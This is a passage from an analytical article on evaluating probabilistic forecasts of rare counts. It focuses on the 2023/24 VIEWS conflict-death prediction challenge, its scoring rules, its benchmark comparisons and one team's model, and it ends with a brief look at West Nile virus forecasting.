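Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run VIEWS, a system that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. For their 2023/24 contest, 13 teams entered 24 models. The teams forecast monthly deaths for every country, every grid cell in Africa and the Middle East, or both. Most submitted samples of up to 1,000 possible death tolls for each place and month.

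*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* reports no deaths in 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-months. Even over a full year, from August 2024 to July 2025, only 1,168 of 13,110 grid cells (8.9%) had at least one death, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025).

The organizers asked for distributions because governments and aid agencies want to know about unlikely disasters as well as the most likely outcome. Warnings are most useful before large-scale violence breaks out in a place that has seen little of it. Point forecasts tend to stay near zero at that stage, since tension can last a long time without turning into war, while a distribution can show a small but alarming risk. PRIO argues that policymakers could act earlier if they knew that a month with 10 expected deaths also had a small chance of 1,000.

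An earlier VIEWS contest showed another weakness of point forecasts. The task was to predict changes in the number of deaths. Most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change by common error measures, and they were especially poor at anticipating conflict in places that had been peaceful.

The new contest used three scores. The main one is the CRPS. The second is the interval score, which is the width of the forecast's central 90% interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

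The third is a version of the logarithmic score called the ignorance score. The organizers sort the possible death tolls into 11 bins, from "0" to "more than 1,000". They resample each forecast to 1,000 draws and add one draw to every bin, so that no bin has a probability of zero. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of draws in the bin that contains the outcome. The worst possible score is about 10. The organizers acknowledge that the binning makes this score improper.

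The interval score is not very informative for grid cells. If a forecast puts the chance of any deaths below 5%, its 90% interval runs from 0 to 0, the same as for a forecast that puts all its probability on zero. One benchmark draws from the worldwide record of the past 20 years, and no more than 1.9% of its draws for grid cells are above zero, so it gets the same interval score as the all-zero forecast in every year.

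### Simple benchmarks for conflict deaths

The organizers published the CRPS of four benchmarks for country-level forecasts. One of them, "Last month repeated", uses a Poisson distribution centered on the number of deaths in October of the year before, the last month of data available to forecasters.

| Year | Always zero | Last month repeated | Country's past 12 months | Worldwide history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
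| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 23.6 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 86.6 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 | 120.3 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |

A forecast based on each country's past 12 months, a benchmark the organizers call "conflictology", was the best in every year except 2022. Its average score over the six years was 13% lower than that of the all-zero forecast.

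The benchmark that repeats the last month's count failed badly in 2023, probably because the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was extremely deadly in October 2022 and ended with a ceasefire in November. That year raised the benchmark's six-year average score (lower is better) to 158, far above the 57 for always forecasting zero. Without 2023, it would have averaged 54, slightly better than the all-zero forecast's 57.5.

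Repeating the last month failed by CRPS in 2023, but it looks clearly better than always forecasting zero by the ignorance score, at 1.12 versus 1.61. A few enormous misses can dominate the CRPS, while the ignorance score limits the penalty for each of them. The CRPS is probably more relevant to an aid agency that would have sent supplies to the wrong country because of such a miss.

For grid cells, the all-zero forecast is much harder to beat. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* reports a six-year average CRPS of 0.45 for the all-zero forecast and 0.51 for a forecast based on each cell's own past 12 months. Twelve values from a single cell make a noisy forecast. Adding the past 12 months of its eight neighbors gives 108 values and lowers the average to 0.45, about the same as the all-zero forecast.

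### Six years of forecasts against zero

In the model by Mittermaier and colleagues, a classifier estimates the chance of any deaths in each grid cell and month. A second component, trained only on cell-months with deaths, forecasts how many there would be if any occurred. If the estimated chance is 3%, the final forecast consists of 30 draws from the second component and 970 zeros.

Another variant used either all zeros or only positive draws, depending on whether the predicted chance of a positive count passed a threshold. It did significantly worse, probably because it treats even a small chance as either 0 or 1.

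The table compares the model with a forecast of zero everywhere. For an all-zero forecast, both scores equal the average number of deaths.

| Year | CRPS, model | Absolute error, model | Both scores, all-zero | CRPS skill of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1487 | 0.1444 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1153 | 0.1154 | 12% |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1311 | 0.1319 | 11% |
| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9383 | 0.9398 | 2% |
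| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1396 | 1.1375 | 1% |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2275 | 0.2236 | 4% |

The model has a better CRPS than the all-zero forecast in all six years. But its absolute error is higher in 2018, 2022 and 2023 and practically equal in 2019, so there would be little reason to use the model if it were evaluated on absolute error alone.

Part of the reason is that Mittermaier and colleagues used the mode, the highest point of a smoothed version of each distribution, as their point forecast instead of the median, which minimizes expected absolute error. If the model's distributions were correct, the medians would do at least as well on average as forecasting zero everywhere, but the modes could do worse. The all-zero forecast missed all of the roughly 22,700 deaths in 2018, and the modes' total absolute error was about 700 deaths higher. We can't tell from these results how well the medians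 would have done.

The paper's squared errors are also for the mode, so they don't measure how well the means of its distributions followed the deaths. Unlike the squared errors for demand, they can't serve as a rough guide to the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The correlations the paper does report are between yearly average scores and total deaths.

The model's skill looks small in 2021 and 2022 because those years had far more deaths, many of them in events that no forecast came close to predicting. The gain in CRPS over the all-zero forecast was 0.014 in 2018 and 0.015 in 2021, but as a share of the total score it fell from 10% to 2%.

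The model's lead over some benchmarks by ignorance score is also misleading. Mittermaier and colleagues give the benchmark based on a cell's own past 12 months a score of about 0.86 in every year, while the organizers report 0.08 to 0.10. The most likely explanation is that they did not resample the 12 values to 1,000 before adding a draw to each of the 11 bins. Without resampling, zero has a share of only 13/23, or 57%, even if all 12 values are zero, which gives a score of 0.82 when nobody dies. The model's scores, which run from 0.066 to 0.086, are still better than the organizers' figures for the benchmark in all six years, but only narrowly.

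### Knowing where but not when

Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models are better at predicting where people will die than when. In the cells they plot, the forecasts change much less from month to month than the number of deaths does. The model also predicts higher risk for whole groups of cells near active fighting, although deaths then occur in only some of them. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it predicted a less than 1% chance of deaths, but many people died.

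This conclusion rests on a few example cells and on earlier studies that found the same, without a separate measurement of timing. The benchmark based on a cell and its neighbors provides a rough check. Its forecast is the same for all 12 months of a year, so it reflects only where violence has recently occurred. From 2019 to 2022, the model's CRPS was 0.3% to 5% lower than this benchmark's, so any ability to predict timing within the year probably improved the model's score very little. A correlation pooled over all cells and months would hide this weakness, as in the earlier warehouse example.

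Some of this weakness comes from the available data. Many known risk factors, such as poverty, hardly change from month to month, and for many countries the data arrive late. Recent violence is often the only detailed information that changes monthly. The contest's rules also left a gap of two months between the last data and the first forecast, so a forecast for December 2018 had to rely on data from October 2017 or earlier. A forecaster with more recent data might predict timing better, and the highest correlation her forecasts could reach would be higher.

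### Forecasts for a year that had not happened yet

The tests for 2018 to 2023 used past data, so the teams could have adjusted their models after seeing the results. The contest therefore also asked for forecasts of July 2024 to June 2025, which the teams submitted before that period began.

In February 2025, PRIO reported that the conflictology benchmark was ahead of all the teams' models for both countries and grid cells. The models by Mittermaier and colleagues came closest to it for grid cells. The team later reported that, in the organizers' evaluation, its models ranked first among all contributions for grid cells. That ranking left out the benchmarks, so we can't tell from it whether any team had overtaken conflictology by the end.

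The organizers planned to publish a separate article on the results in the fall of 2025, but they do not appear to have done so. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to a funder, the contest ended with an event for participants in 2025, and the results are on an online dashboard and a leaderboard.

Even a full evaluation would cover only one year, and a few wars account for most of the deaths. *DynAttn* reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine in the 12 months from August 2024, more than three times as many as in any other country. A country-level ranking by unscaled CRPS may therefore depend heavily on how well each model forecast that war.

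VIEWS also issues its own regular forecasts. According to a release on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, these correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. These counts are hard to judge without a benchmark. Many wars last for years, so a list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries might have done as well.

### Disease counts

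There is much less evidence from disease counts. The Swiss flu data that Held and Meyer used run into thousands of cases, so they are of little use for judging forecasts of series that are mostly zero. Counts of rare infections such as West Nile virus are more like the counts for spare parts and grid cells. *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA* (Harp, Holcomb and colleagues, 2025) compared several models using the logarithmic score and the weighted interval score, which combines interval scores for several widths. Both scores evaluate distributions, and neither measures how closely the forecast means followed the number of cases.
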